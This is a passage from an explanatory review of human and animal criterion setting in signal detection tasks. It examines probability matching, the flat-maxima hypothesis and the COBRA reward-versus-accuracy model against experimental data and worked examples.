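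Numbers make a cleaner test because the experimenter controls the two bell curves. In *A comparison of recognition memory to numerical decision* (Healy and Kubovy, 1977), Yale students saw five-digit numbers, each supposedly a person's height in tenths of a millimetre, and decided whether the person was a man or a woman. In each block of 40 heights, either half or a quarter were men's. The computer told the students which proportion applied and then quizzed them on it. They also learned the right answer after every trial.

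With men's heights as the signal, the optimal beta is 1 in the half-and-half blocks and 3 in the others. In the first experiment the average was 1.26 in the half-and-half blocks and 1.65 in the others. The second experiment had an easier and a harder version:

| | Average d' with 25% men | Beta with 50% men | Beta with 25% men | Beta a matcher would use with 25% men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 1.18 | 1.26 | 1.65 | 1.7 |
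| Second experiment, easier | 1.18 | 1.34 | 1.57 | 1.7 |
| Second experiment, harder | 0.42 | 1.04 | 1.23 | 1.3 |

The last column is calculated from the average d', so it is only approximate, but the agreement is close. The optimal beta is 3 at every level of difficulty, whereas a matcher's beta falls as the task gets harder, and the students' betas fell too. The half-and-half blocks fit matching a little less well. A matcher's beta would be 1 there, but the students already leaned towards "woman" in two of the three cases, so their cutoffs moved less than the fourth column suggests.

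Classmates of these students had to say whether they had seen each number in a list a moment earlier, with the same base rates, quizzes and feedback. In the first experiment, their beta was 1.36 when half the numbers were old and 1.35 when a quarter were, which wouldn't happen if they were matching their answers to the base rate. So even people who knew the base rate, and had just typed it in, didn't always match their answers to it.

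Practice matters as well. In the second experiment, by the last of the four blocks with 25% men, beta had risen to 1.88 in the easier height task and 1.54 in the harder one. These are a little above the matching values, but with a standard error of 0.13 not by enough to settle anything. The Texas observers had far more practice, and their median beta in the hard version was 2.41, where a matcher's would be 1.6. It implies that they chose the commoner category on about 85% of trials, compared with 75% for a matcher and 89% for an optimal observer. (The easy version is a poor test, because there the matcher and the optimal observer differ by only three percentage points.)

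Rats with long training don't seem to match either. Hume (1974), in *Optimal response biases and the slope of ROC curves*, rewarded five rats for reporting whether a burst of noise was the louder of two, with 3,000 trials at each base rate. Hume, citing Thomas and Legge, thought that humans usually match in such experiments. The rats came close to the optimum, and closest when the louder noise was hard to detect, which is where matching and the optimum differ most.

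The large online experiment of 2026, by contrast, is consistent with matching, though perhaps by coincidence. When a cue announced odds of 3:1, which overstated the true odds, participants' median cutoffs imply that they chose the favoured side on about 74% to 79% of trials. Someone who believed the cue and matched their answers to it would have aimed for 75%. Matching would explain why people seemed to shift too little for the announced odds and too far for the true ones. But they would have had to keep a rough tally of their own answers while several kinds of cue came up in random order. They may instead have given the announced odds about three quarters of their proper weight.

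### Matching without meaning to

Observers who get feedback can match their answers to the base rate without estimating it. Suppose an observer raises the cutoff by a small step after each false alarm and lowers it by the same step after each miss. The cutoff drifts until the two errors are equally common. The observer then answers "signal" as often as signals occur, because the false alarms make up for the misses. Thomas linked matching to this sort of criterion adjustment in 1975.

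Feedback affects the cutoff. Friedman, Carterette and colleagues (1968), in *Comparisons of some learning models for response bias in signal detection*, sometimes gave listeners false feedback. The more often the feedback reported a signal, the more willing listeners were to say "yes", whether or not the feedback was correct. This result fits equally well with listeners moving their cutoff after errors and with listeners keeping a running estimate of how common signals are. Neither process can fully explain conservative placement, because the 2026 participants shifted their cutoff less than the announced odds warranted even without feedback.

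### Choosing an answer or setting the cutoff

In *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability*, Norton, Acerbi and colleagues (2019) used two tasks to separate how people choose an answer from what they believe about the odds. Eleven observers, one of them an author, learned two overlapping categories of tilted ellipses (d' of about 1.5), then did each task in a separate session. In the *covert-criterion* task, they saw an ellipse and pressed a key for category A or B, as in most experiments. In the *overt-criterion* task, they first rotated a line to show where they wanted the boundary between the categories. An ellipse then appeared, and they scored a point if it fell on the correct side of their line.

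In both tasks the probability of category A jumped, without warning, every 80 to 120 trials, to one of five values between 20% and 80%. Observers found out the true category after every trial. Norton and colleagues fitted about a dozen models of how people might track these changes. The best simple one has two parts: a running average of the last few categories, which mostly forgets anything more than about five trials old, and a constant pull towards 50%. The estimate that determines the cutoff is

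$$\tilde p = w\,\hat p + (1-w)\times 0.5$$

where p̂ is the running average and w is the weight people give it. An observer with a w of 1 has no pull towards neutral.

The average w was 0.58 when people chose a category and 0.74 when they set the line. If the running average stands at 80%, the first weight turns it into 67% and the second into 72%. People therefore act on odds of 2.1:1 or 2.6:1 when their own recent experience suggests 4:1, which is about 52% or 69% of the optimal shift. (A fixed-cutoff matcher would make 56% of it.)

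Most other explanations predict no such difference between the tasks. If people misjudged how common category A was, or had the wrong idea of the two bell curves, they would make the same mistake in both tasks and be equally conservative in both. The tasks differed in the kind of response, so Norton and colleagues suspect that part of the conservatism comes from a poor rule for choosing between answers, such as probability matching. People can't use such a rule when they set a line instead of choosing an answer.

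This argument works better for the weighted coin than for Thomas and Legge's cutoff. Someone who wanted a fifth of the ellipses on one side of the line could rotate it until they were, and would then be as conservative in the overt task as in the covert one. So the comparison favours the weighted coin, which practised observers in other studies don't seem to use. But these observers had only 200 training trials before each task and may not count as practised.

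A faulty choice rule can't fully explain the pull towards neutral, because w was still well below 1 in the overt task. Some of that pull is present before people choose an answer.

The gap between the tasks may have other explanations. Seeing the ellipse lie across one's own line is more informative than hearing that a key press was wrong, and people who are less sure of the odds may rely more on an assumption of 50:50. Training may also have contributed, because it used the covert task with equal base rates, and the habit could have carried over more strongly to the task that looked the same. The evidence for the gap is also modest (p = 0.03), and people who were more conservative in one task were not reliably more conservative in the other. However, the gap doesn't depend on the running-average model, since a different learning model gave weights of 0.31 and 0.66.

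### What matching leaves out

Matching answers to the base rate doesn't explain how people respond to payoffs. When signal and noise are equally common, a matcher says "signal" half the time and keeps a neutral cutoff, whatever the answers are worth. In 1981 Healy and Kubovy published another experiment with heights, using a d' of 1 and unequal base rates, unequal payoffs or both. People's cutoffs fell between neutral and the optimum in every case, so payoffs did shift them, though less than base rates did.

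Thomas and Legge had seen the problem and extended their rule to payoffs in which an error loses whatever the correct answer would have won. With equal base rates, the extended rule predicts that people match their answers to the payoffs. If a correct "signal" is worth a quarter of the total for the two correct answers, they should say "signal" a quarter of the time. This fitted one listener in Green and Swets's 1966 book, but it failed on a fuller set of data from Galanter and Holman, which Dusoir reanalysed. No observer in any condition shifted as far as the rule predicted. When a correct "signal" earned 2.5 cents and a correct "noise" a tenth of a cent, the rule predicted 1.92 "signal" answers for every signal presented, but one observer gave fewer than 1.75 and another fewer than 1.80. With the payoffs reversed, it predicted 0.08, and the same two observers gave more than 0.25 and more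 than 0.35.

The extended rule also predicts a larger shift for payoffs than for base rates, while most experiments find the reverse. At a d' of 1, it would move the cutoff to 0.76 for a 3:1 payoff and to 0.48 for a 3:1 base rate. In the 2026 experiment, the rule predicts that people would choose the better-paid side on 75% of trials, but their median cutoffs imply 56% to 59%. This test is not exact, because errors carried no penalty.

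A more natural extension is an error-correcting cutoff that people move further after a costlier mistake. If the step after a false alarm is three times the step after a miss, the cutoff settles where misses are three times as common as false alarms. At a d' of 1 with equal base rates, that is again 0.48, the same cutoff that a 3:1 base rate would produce. This version would explain why people shift their cutoff too little for both base rates and payoffs, but not why the shortfall is larger for payoffs. Hume's rats raise a similar difficulty, because they settled between the cutoff that earned most and the one that was right most often when the rewards were unequal, though they had shown no sign of matching when the base rates changed.

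## Do people stop adjusting because further adjustment hardly pays?

People who shift their cutoff only half as far as is optimal can earn almost as much as if they had shifted it all the way. Those who learn from their winnings might therefore stop early, because the extra gain from moving further is too small to notice. Psychologists call this the *flat-maxima hypothesis*, after the nearly level top of the curve of reward against cutoff position. It gives a good reason for people to learn slowly, but it doesn't explain why they usually stop on the neutral side of the optimum, or why they fall short in experiments that give them no feedback.

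### The top of the reward curve

Take the earlier example of a 3:1 payoff at a d' of 1, in which a correct rejection earns three points and a hit earns one. The *expected-reward curve* plots long-run winnings against the position of the cutoff, and these are some of the points on it:

| Share of the optimal shift | Cutoff (c) | Average points in 120 trials | Percentage of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
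| 0% (neutral) | 0 | 166 | 89% |
| 25% | 0.27 | 176 | 94% |
| 50% | 0.55 | 182 | 98% |
| 75% | 0.82 | 186 | 99.5% |
| 100% (optimal) | 1.10 | 187 | 100% |
| 150% | 1.65 | 185 | 99% |
| Always saying "noise" | none | 180 | 96% |

The first quarter of the shift adds about ten points and the last quarter adds less than one.

Luck makes the later gains even harder to notice. In a block of 60 signal and 60 noise trials, the optimal cutoff earns an average of only four points more than the halfway cutoff, while chance varies the total winnings with a standard deviation of about six points at the optimal cutoff and nine at the halfway one. Someone who compared the cutoffs by total winnings would need nearly 30 blocks, or more than 3,000 trials, with each before the difference stood out from chance. The Texas observers had 480 trials with feedback in each condition.

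Von Winterfeldt and Edwards argued in their 1973 report, which became a journal article in 1982, that whenever people choose a point on a continuous scale, a sizeable error usually lowers the reward only slightly. They found the same flatness in rewards for estimating probabilities accurately, and cited others who had found it in rules for deciding when to stop collecting evidence. By their account, researchers had already rediscovered it "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times". One of them was Green, who noticed in 1960 that listeners gave the two answers closer to equally often than they should have, and suspected that the shape of the reward curve was the main reason.

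Von Winterfeldt and Edwards saw this as partly good news, because it might explain how the world functions despite so many bad decisions. It was bad news for experimenters, though, because payoffs show a volunteer what to do but "don't punish him much for not doing it".

Their formula for the loss rests on a simple fact: two cutoffs give different answers only when the evidence falls between them. Let S be the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong answer, with one value for noise trials and another for signal trials. For normal curves of equal width, the average loss per trial from using c instead of the optimal cutoff is

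$$P(\text{noise})\,S_{\text{noise}}\Bigl[\Phi\bigl(c_{\text{opt}}+\tfrac{d'}{2}\bigr)-\Phi\bigl(c+\tfrac{d'}{2}\bigr)\Bigr]-P(\text{signal})\,S_{\text{signal}}\Bigl[\Phi\bigl(c_{\text{opt}}-\tfrac{d'}{2}\bigr)-\Phi\bigl(c-\tfrac{d'}{2}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where Φ is the area of the standard bell curve below a point. In the example, about 18 of the 120 trials fall between the halfway cutoff and the optimal one. Some 5.5 of these are noise trials, on which the halfway observer gives a false alarm and forgoes three points, for a loss of 16.6. The other 12.3 are signal trials, on which the halfway observer earns a point that the optimal observer gives up. The net loss is therefore only 4.2 points.

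The 98% figure slightly overstates how well the halfway observer does. An observer who ignored the screen and always said "noise" would earn 180 points, so using the evidence as well as possible adds only 6.6. The halfway observer gains 2.4 of those points, or 36%. The median Texas observer in the hard version, who made 32% of the optimal shift for payoffs, would average 178 points here, less than if they had ignored the evidence. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards recognised this problem with lopsided payoffs and advised experimenters to avoid them unless opposing base rates balanced them.

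### Better evidence and bigger stakes

The height and steepness of the curve depend on d'. When d' is large, few trials fall near the cutoff, so misplacing it seldom changes an answer. When d' is small, many trials fall there, but the evidence on them favours neither answer strongly, so the gains and losses from changed answers nearly cancel. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards concluded that, with equal base rates and stakes, the curve is steepest when d' is between 2 and 3. They estimated that a cutoff one standard deviation out of place reduces winnings by about 10% or less. More precisely, the loss is 12% at a d' of 2, about 10% at 1 or 3, and about 6% at 0.5 or 4.

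Raising the stakes also steepens the curve. If every payoff is ten times as large, the halfway observer loses 42 points instead of 4, although this is still about 2% of the maximum. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards recommended larger payoffs anyway, because people are paid in money, not percentages. They mentioned an experiment that offered up to $10 for a single response. But larger payoffs can only make people care more about finding the better cutoff. They don't make it easier to identify from results, because they multiply the effect of luck by the same factor.

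Von Winterfeldt and Edwards admitted that nobody had yet done the obvious experiments, which would vary the flatness of the expected-payoff curve to see whether people's cutoffs changed. Most researchers had combined unequal payoffs with difficult discriminations, which made the curve very flat near the optimum.

### Climbing the curve

A flat curve affects behaviour only if people respond to its slope. In 1992, Busemeyer and Myung proposed that people adjust their decision rules by *hill climbing*, and tested the idea with a task in which volunteers had to learn a cutoff. The simplest hill climber moves the cutoff a little, continues in the same direction if winnings rise, and turns back if they fall. Near the best cutoff, a step changes winnings so little that the climber can easily mistake a lucky gain for an improvement or see no reason to go on.

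The flat-maxima hypothesis turns this into a prediction by assuming that people stop when the slope falls to some fixed value. Suppose they stop when moving the cutoff another tenth of a standard deviation would add only about 0.6 points per 120 trials. With the same 3:1 payoffs, a person who starts at neutral would stop here:

| d' | Optimal cutoff | Stopping point | Distance short of the optimum | Share of the optimal shift |
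|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.20 | 1.40 | 0.79 | 64% |
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.86 | 0.24 | 78% |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 76% |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 59% |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 7% |

The person's cutoff is closest to the optimal one at intermediate values of d', where the payoff curve bends most sharply. The person completes the largest share of the optimal shift at a slightly lower d', between 1 and 2. At a d' of 4, the person barely moves the cutoff, because even the neutral cutoff produces few errors.

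Bohil and Maddox designed the Texas experiment partly to test this hypothesis, and concluded that people came closer to the optimum where the curve was steeper. The hypothesis correctly predicts the direction of this difference, but not its size. The stopping slope in the table is the slope at which the median observer stopped for payoffs in the easy version (d' = 2.16). The same slope predicts a share of about 78% in the hard version, but the median observer there reached only 32%. At that point, each further step would still have raised the payoff more than four times as much as at the stopping point in the easy version. Conversely, someone who used the hard version's stopping slope in the easy version would hardly have moved from neutral.

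These figures come from the medians of only eight people, but a fourfold difference is unlikely to come from rounding or a few unusual observers. Something besides the slope of the payoff curve probably limited how far people adjusted in the hard version. The same laboratory later added people's desire to be correct to its model, because the curve's flatness alone described early learning better than later learning.

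The hypothesis also has trouble explaining why people respond more to base rates than to payoffs. The loss formula contains only the product of each state's probability and its stakes. Suppose noise is three times as common as signal and every correct answer earns two points. The reward curve is the same as when noise and signal are equally common and a correct answer earns three points for noise and one for signal. Identical curves can't explain why the Texas observers' shares were 80% for base rates and 32% for payoffs.

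Von Winterfeldt and Edwards thought flatness could explain this difference. They pictured people setting a cutoff on the *probability* of a signal given the evidence. Changing the payoffs moves the best cutoff on that scale, whereas changing the base rate moves the probabilities themselves and alters how flat the curve is near the cutoff. That might matter if people calculate probabilities, but they would then already be using the base rate and wouldn't need to learn its effect from their winnings. If people instead move a cutoff on the evidence scale, as the hill-climbing account assumes, the base-rate and payoff problems are the same.

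### Weak signals

According to *Subjects adjust criterion on errors in perceptual decision tasks* (2018), the slope of the reward curve drives the cutoff towards the optimum. The paper gives an explicit equation for the loss, which rises steeply on either side of the optimum when discrimination is good and gently when it is poor. The slope should therefore move the cutoff strongly when signals are clear and weakly when they are faint. This agrees with von Winterfeldt and Edwards up to a d' of about 2, above which their curves begin to flatten again.

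*Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* reports larger gaps between people's criteria and the optimal ones at low contrast, as flat maxima predict. But measuring the gap in units of c would enlarge it for faint signals even if flat maxima had no influence, and at very low contrast this enlargement is enormous.

The optimal cutoff grows without limit as d' approaches zero. With the 3:1 base rates in that experiment, it is 11 standard deviations from neutral at a d' of 0.1 and 55 at a d' of 0.02. Observers can do almost as well with a much less extreme cutoff. At a d' of 0.1, someone whose cutoff was 2 standard deviations from neutral would be nine short of the optimum but still right on 74.1% of trials instead of 75%. The lowest contrast in the experiment was 0.4%, and the analysis of optimality excluded people whose cutoffs were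 more than 50 standard deviations from the optimum.

The experiment is also a poor test of learning from reward. The experimenters told participants the base rates, trained them before each block and occasionally had them bet on the next category to check that they had understood. But as the paper describes the trials, they ended with the participant's answer and confidence rating, without feedback on whether the answer was right. The seven contrasts also came in random order, so anyone using reward to adjust their criterion would have had to learn from seven different reward curves at once.

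When signals are faint, the curve is flat only far from neutral, where the observer already gives the common answer on nearly every trial. With 3:1 base rates and a d' of 0.5, a person who stays at neutral is right about 60% of the time, while the optimal observer is right 75% of the time. At a d' of 2, the figures are 84% and 87%, so staying at neutral loses more accuracy when the evidence is poor.

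### Learning without climbing

*Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* (De la Cuesta-Ferrer, Koß and colleagues, 2025) examines how cutoffs change with reward in four rats and four pigeons. The rats learned to sort sounds into low and high by poking their noses into one of two ports, and the pigeons did a similar task with shades of grey. The experimenters changed how often each stimulus appeared and how often a correct answer earned a reward. They usually kept each condition for ten sessions, which for the rats were about 500 trials each.

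Between the first three sessions and the last three, the rats generally moved their cutoffs towards the position that would earn the most. By the end they were collecting about 97% of the rewards available to them. This is weak evidence that their cutoffs were close to optimal, because in the human example an observer who makes only half the optimal shift collects 98%. The cutoffs themselves are better evidence. Across animals and conditions, the rats' final cutoffs correlated with the optimal ones at 0.85, and the pigeons' at about 0.56.

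The rats earned a reward on 87% of trials in the "rich" conditions and 44% in the "lean" conditions, but the relative value of the two answers was unchanged. The reward curve was therefore half as high and half as steep in the lean conditions, so an animal that stopped adjusting at a fixed slope should have ended up further from the optimum. Instead, the average shifts were larger in the lean conditions, at 0.53 versus 0.52 in one direction and 0.51 versus 0.41 in the other. With only four rats, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but nothing suggests that less frequent rewards made them stop sooner.

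De la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues explain the animals' behaviour with a rule that involves no comparison of winnings at all. After each reward, the animal moves its cutoff slightly so that the rewarded answer becomes more likely next time. A "leak" also pulls the cutoff back towards neutral by a small fraction of its distance. In the version that fitted best, the leak acts only after a reward, and a reward for a difficult stimulus moves the cutoff further than one for an easy stimulus. If every step were the same size, the cutoff would settle at

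$$c = \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}\times\frac{R_{\text{noise}}-R_{\text{signal}}}{R_{\text{noise}}+R_{\text{signal}}}$$

where δ is the size of the step, γ is the fraction of the cutoff that survives the leak, and each R is the average reward per trial from giving that answer. Halving all the rewards leaves the result unchanged, as in the rich and lean conditions. The rule also resembles the matching law, a finding from animal learning that choices follow the relative rewards they bring. *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* develops that connection in detail.

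If a three-point reward counts as three one-point rewards in the human example, the rule leads to the halfway cutoff when δ/(1 − γ) is about 0.80, to the optimum when it is about 1.33, and past the optimum when it is higher. The leak keeps drawing the cutoff back towards neutral, so the rule can produce a conservative cutoff without relying on the flat top of the curve. The rule doesn't explain why the leak should be strong enough to do this in people.

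A reward on the previous trial strongly influenced the rats' next choice, while a missing reward had about a fifth of the effect. *Subjects adjust criterion on errors in perceptual decision tasks*, by contrast, proposes that observers correct their cutoff after mistakes. Differences between the tasks may partly explain the disagreement. In the lean conditions, many correct answers went unrewarded, so a missing reward was poor evidence of a mistake, whereas people in experiments are often told the correct answer.

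Long practice probably helped the animals. Each rat had about 5,000 trials per condition over ten sessions, roughly ten times as many as a Texas observer had with feedback. This fits the idea that people fall short because a flat curve makes learning slow. But practice doesn't always bring animals to the optimum. De la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues report that in some of their earlier experiments, rats settled on cutoffs that were consistently not extreme enough.

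### Why stop on the neutral side?

A payoff curve that is flat near its peak gives people little reason to set their cutoff exactly at the optimum, but if anything it favours overshooting over falling short. In the 3:1 example, a cutoff one standard deviation short of the optimum loses 17 points in 120 trials, while one a standard deviation past it loses only 4. People whose cutoffs drifted under the influence of reward should therefore spend more time past the optimum than short of it. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards themselves accepted that flatness might produce random errors, systematic ones or both.

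The hypothesis explains the observed pattern only if people start at neutral and move toward the optimum from there. That assumption was reasonable in Texas, where observers practised with equal base rates and payoffs before each change. A test would be to first give people payoffs that call for a very strict cutoff, then reduce the payoff ratio to 3:1. If flatness alone is responsible, they should stop too far from neutral. If they move past the optimum and settle on the neutral side, something other than flatness must be moving them toward neutral.

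Slow learning from winnings can't explain why people shift their criteria too little in experiments without feedback. Participants in the 2026 online experiment didn't get the information they needed to learn this way, yet their shifts still fell well short of what would have earned the most points.

Another version of the hypothesis may still be true, in which people could work out a better cutoff but don't think it worth the effort. The stakes in the 2026 experiment were low enough for this. Judging by the median cutoffs, the typical participant missed out on only about 3% of the available points. But to stop for that reason, participants would need some sense of how little they were missing. They might have got that sense from everyday life, where moderate errors of judgement often make little difference, though nothing in the experiment shows that they did.

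How much people lose by stopping early depends on the odds and on the consequences of an error. When errors earn nothing and the favoured answer pays very well, winnings can stay near the maximum because that answer brings in nearly all the money. When errors do harm, the total harm is a more useful measure. Suppose signal and noise are equally common, d' is 2, and one error does three times as much harm as the other. Stopping halfway to the optimum then raises the average harm from errors by about 6%. If the worse error does 99 times as much harm, stopping halfway more than doubles the average.

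## Do people give up reward in order to be right more often?

When one correct answer pays three times as much as the other, people have to be wrong more often to earn the most. Maddox and Bohil suggested in 1998 that people want to be right as well as earn points, so they settle on a cutoff between the one that earns the most and the one that makes them right most often. They called this the *competition between reward and accuracy* hypothesis, or COBRA.

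COBRA naturally explains why people respond less to payoffs than to base rates. It also led to a form of feedback that more than tripled people's adjustment to payoffs in a difficult task. But it doesn't explain why people adjust too little for base rates, and its supporters inferred how much people want to be right from the same cutoffs they wanted to explain.

### A compromise between two cutoffs

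The hypothesis fits in one line:

$$c = w\,c_{\text{accuracy}} + (1-w)\,c_{\text{reward}}$$

Here c_accuracy is the cutoff that gives the most correct answers, c_reward is the cutoff that earns the most, and w is the weight, between 0 and 1, a person gives to being right. With a 3:1 payoff, equal base rates and a d' of 1, the accuracy cutoff is 0 and the reward cutoff is 1.10, so someone with a w of 0.5 would use a cutoff of 0.55. With a 3:1 base rate, equal payoffs and the same d', both cutoffs are 1.10, so a person would use 1.10 whatever their w.

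The idea that people give up reward to be right more often fits the Texas experiment in Bohil and Maddox's *Category discriminability, base-rate, and payoff effects in perceptual categorization*. In the hard version, people made 80% of the optimal shift for base rates but only 32% for payoffs. When base rate and payoff conflicted, most cutoffs favoured the more common category, as expected if people care about being right.

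The sizes of the betas fit less well. In the hard version, the payoff result implies a w of 0.68. With that weight, the formula gives a beta of 2.1 when base rate and payoff conflict and 4.3 when they agree. The observed medians were 1.6 (when A was the more common category) and 3.13. Both are closer to neutral than the formula predicts, as one would expect if people also respond too weakly to base rates.

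An experiment that changes only the payoffs can't test COBRA, because w is then one minus the share of the optimal shift that people make. A share of 32% gives a w of 0.68 whatever the real cause. Accuracy is highest at the neutral criterion, so anyone who stops between neutral and the optimum will be right more often than an optimal observer, whatever made them stop. This higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence for COBRA, although the Texas laboratory counted it in the model's favour.

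The formula may also be wrong about how people compromise. They could switch between the two cutoffs from trial to trial instead of using one in between. The laboratory acknowledged this and chose the average partly because it was easy to model. The two strategies are hard to tell apart. At a d' of 1, someone who used a cutoff of 0 on half the trials and 1.10 on the rest would appear to have a single cutoff of 0.48 and a d' of 0.87.

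### Adding the flat reward curve

COBRA alone predicts perfect adjustment to base rates. Maddox (2002), in *Toward a unified theory of decision criterion learning in perceptual categorization*, describes people's base-rate criteria as "nearly optimal", but an adjustment of 80% still falls well short. To explain this shortfall, Maddox and Dodd (2001) combined COBRA with the flat-maxima hypothesis. In their *hybrid model*, people stop improving their reward cutoff when the reward curve becomes too flat, and the wish to be right then pulls that cutoff towards the accuracy cutoff.

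Suppose, as in the earlier hill-climbing example, that d' is 1 and someone stops at 0.86 because the curve is flat. If the 3:1 ratio is a base rate, the model's cutoff stays there, at 78% of the optimal shift. If the ratio is a payoff and w is 0.5, the cutoff falls to 0.43, or 39%. Both percentages are fairly close to the Texas medians, so one stopping slope and one weight describe the hard version quite well.

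The same slope and weight don't fit the easy version. They give about 74% for base rates and 37% for payoffs, but the medians were 93% and 74%. If the base-rate result shows how far each reward cutoff had moved, the weight w must be about 0.60 in the hard version and 0.20 in the easy one.

The researchers expected a difference in this direction, because moving to the optimal cutoff lowers accuracy by eight percentage points when d' is 1 and by only three when it is 2.2. But the formula already includes the distance between the two cutoffs. Letting w vary with difficulty as well makes the model more flexible and harder to refute.

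Maddox reviewed applications of the hybrid model to several kinds of problem, including ones with different levels of d', payoff tables and feedback, and reported that it accounted for the data well every time. More than twenty years later, research on learning in perceptual decisions still lacked a unified account, according to *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law*.

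### Feedback from someone who makes mistakes

A better test of COBRA is to change how much people care about being right and see whether their cutoffs move. The Texas laboratory tried to do this with feedback.

Feedback in these experiments usually shows what the correct answer would have earned, which in effect compares the volunteer with someone who is never wrong. With a 3:1 payoff, that person would earn 240 points in 120 trials, while the best achievable strategy at a d' of 1 earns about 187. The laboratory instead compared volunteers with the *optimal classifier*, an imaginary observer who always uses the best cutoff and is still wrong on 39% of trials. When a volunteer wrongly gave the better-paid answer, the screen often showed that the optimal classifier had earned nothing either. The experimenters hoped this would make people more willing to accept such mistakes.

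The volunteers acted as doctors, choosing between two invented diseases, such as "burlosis" and "namitis". The height of a bar on the screen represented a test result. A correct diagnosis earned three points for one disease and one point for the other. As in the earlier Texas experiment, everyone first practised with equal payoffs.

In the first experiment, published in 2001, 140 students each completed 360 trials with one kind of feedback at one level of difficulty. Averaged over the session, the kind of feedback made no significant difference, but the groups diverged with practice. In a final block of 120 trials without feedback, the students who had trained with feedback based on the optimal classifier were still significantly closer to the optimum.

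The second experiment gave eight paid observers both kinds of feedback at both levels of difficulty. Feedback comparing them with the optimal classifier brought their cutoffs closer to the optimum at a d' of 1, but not reliably at 2.2. The experimenters also fitted competing models to each person's answers in each of the four blocks. The flat-maxima hypothesis alone fitted best in 9 of 16 cases in the first two blocks, and the hybrid model fitted best in 12 of 16 in the last two. COBRA alone fitted best in only 4 of all 32 cases.

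In 2003 the laboratory reported a larger version, in which eight observers came in for 16 daily sessions. The sessions covered every combination of the two kinds of feedback, the two levels of difficulty, payoffs with and without losses, and normal or sixfold payoffs. The optimal beta was always 3. These are the average distances between the observers' cutoffs and the optimum, with the share of the optimal shift that they imply:

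| What the feedback showed | Gap at d' = 1 | Share | Gap at d' = 2.2 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the correct answer would have earned | 0.95 | 14% | 0.26 | 49% |
| What the optimal classifier earned | 0.58 | 47% | 0.25 | 49% |

(The averages include early trials, which is probably one reason why the shares are mostly lower than those in the original Texas experiment.)

The new feedback closed more than a third of the gap in the hard task but had no effect in the easy one. COBRA predicts a smaller benefit when reaching the optimum means giving up less accuracy, but it does not clearly predict zero benefit. Observers in the easy task were still only halfway to the optimum, and under the model, part of that shortfall came from a wish to be right.

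The average fitted w was 0.60 with ordinary feedback and 0.46 with feedback based on the optimal classifier. A version of the hybrid model gave the best fit for each of the eight observers, but for two of them, using the same w for both kinds of feedback did not make the fit significantly worse.

### Caring less about mistakes, or copying the expert?

The new feedback may have worked for another reason. In the 2003 experiment, the screen showed both the patient's true disease and the optimal classifier's points, so an observer could work out which diagnosis the classifier had made. Observers could have learned where to put the cutoff by copying the classifier, without caring any less about being right.

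People might also like to give both answers about equally often, and the new feedback might lead them to drop that habit. With equal base rates, this habit, probability matching and a wish to be right would all pull the cutoff towards neutral.

The best evidence for COBRA comes from unequal base rates, which can separate these explanations. COBRA predicts that the optimal classifier's feedback won't help there, because the criterion that earns the most is also the most accurate. If the feedback works by example or by breaking a habit of giving both answers equally often, it should help with base rates too. The laboratory tested 40 more people with a 3:1 base rate, ten for each combination of feedback and difficulty. Late in the session, the average gap was 0.37 with ordinary feedback and 0.36 with the optimal classifier's. The average optimal shift over the two levels of difficulty was 0.80,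 so they had plenty of room to improve.

A 2005 follow-up is less convincing than it first appears. Five observers each worked with both base rates and payoffs and received both kinds of feedback. The experimenters dropped a sixth, who often repeated one answer or responded at random. The optimal classifier's feedback reduced the average gap for payoffs from 0.78 to 0.57, but the gap for base rates rose from 0.58 to 0.64. The experimenters concluded that this feedback helps only with payoffs.

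In half of the sessions, however, observers received feedback only after every fifth trial, as a combined total. They did worse in those sessions, and it would have been hard for anyone to copy the optimal classifier from a total. In the hard task with feedback after every trial, the results look different:

| Hard task, feedback after every trial | Gap with ordinary feedback | Gap with the optimal classifier's feedback |
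|---|---|---|
| 3:1 payoff | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 3:1 base rate | 0.67 | 0.42 |

The new feedback helped as much with base rates as with payoffs, and four of the five observers improved with base rates. With so few people, this could be chance, and the 40-person test suggests the opposite. But these sessions are the closest to the earlier experiments, and copying would have been easiest in them, so some of the benefit may well have come from copying.

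The experimenters also fitted versions of the hybrid model in which people compromised between reward and matching, or between reward and giving each answer equally often. The version in which people compromised between reward and accuracy fitted four of the five observers best, and the matching version best fitted the fifth.

Ordinary feedback might also make people's cutoffs less steady. People who compare themselves with a perfect performer will keep seeing errors that look avoidable, and may keep moving a cutoff that was already in the right place. For six of the eight observers in the 2003 data, a model in which feedback changed only w did better than one in which it changed only the steadiness of the cutoff. But for five of the eight, a model with both changes did better than either. The new feedback probably made people's cutoffs steadier as well as more extreme.

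### Losses and larger payoffs

If people dislike being wrong, they should dislike it more when a mistake takes points away. In half of the 2003 sessions, the experimenters subtracted one point from every outcome, or six points when payoffs were six times as large. With the normal payoffs, correct answers that had earned three points or one point now earned two or zero, and an error lost a point instead of earning nothing. The subtraction changed neither the optimal cutoff nor the shape of the reward curve, so the flat-maxima explanation predicts no effect.

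Losses did make people slightly worse in the hard task, where the average gap grew from 0.73 to 0.80. In the easy task, the gap was about 0.25 with or without losses. This difference between the tasks was statistically significant, but small compared with the effect of feedback.

Losses don't make everyone perform worse. *The Interaction of Payoff Structure and Regulatory Focus in Classification* reports an experiment in which the situation led some people to concentrate on gains and others on losses. Those who concentrated on gains came closest to optimal when all the payoffs were gains, and those who concentrated on losses did so when all the payoffs were losses. So the effect of losses may depend mostly on which of the two a person is concentrating on.

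Multiplying the payoffs by six should help if flat maxima are to blame, because it steepens the reward curve. It did, but only a little. By the experimenters' figures, the average gap fell from 0.58 to 0.51. (The estimates they give for individual observers imply an even smaller change, from 0.54 to 0.49.)

### A mistake or a preference?

If people value being right for its own sake, their cutoffs may be sensible, and the experimenter may have left something out of the payoff table. Being right is satisfying, and outside the laboratory people who are often wrong lose the trust of others. People also give up little reward by favoring accuracy. With a 3:1 payoff and a d' of 1, someone who shifts only halfway to the reward-maximizing cutoff loses about four points in 120 trials and gets about seven more answers right than someone who goes all the way.

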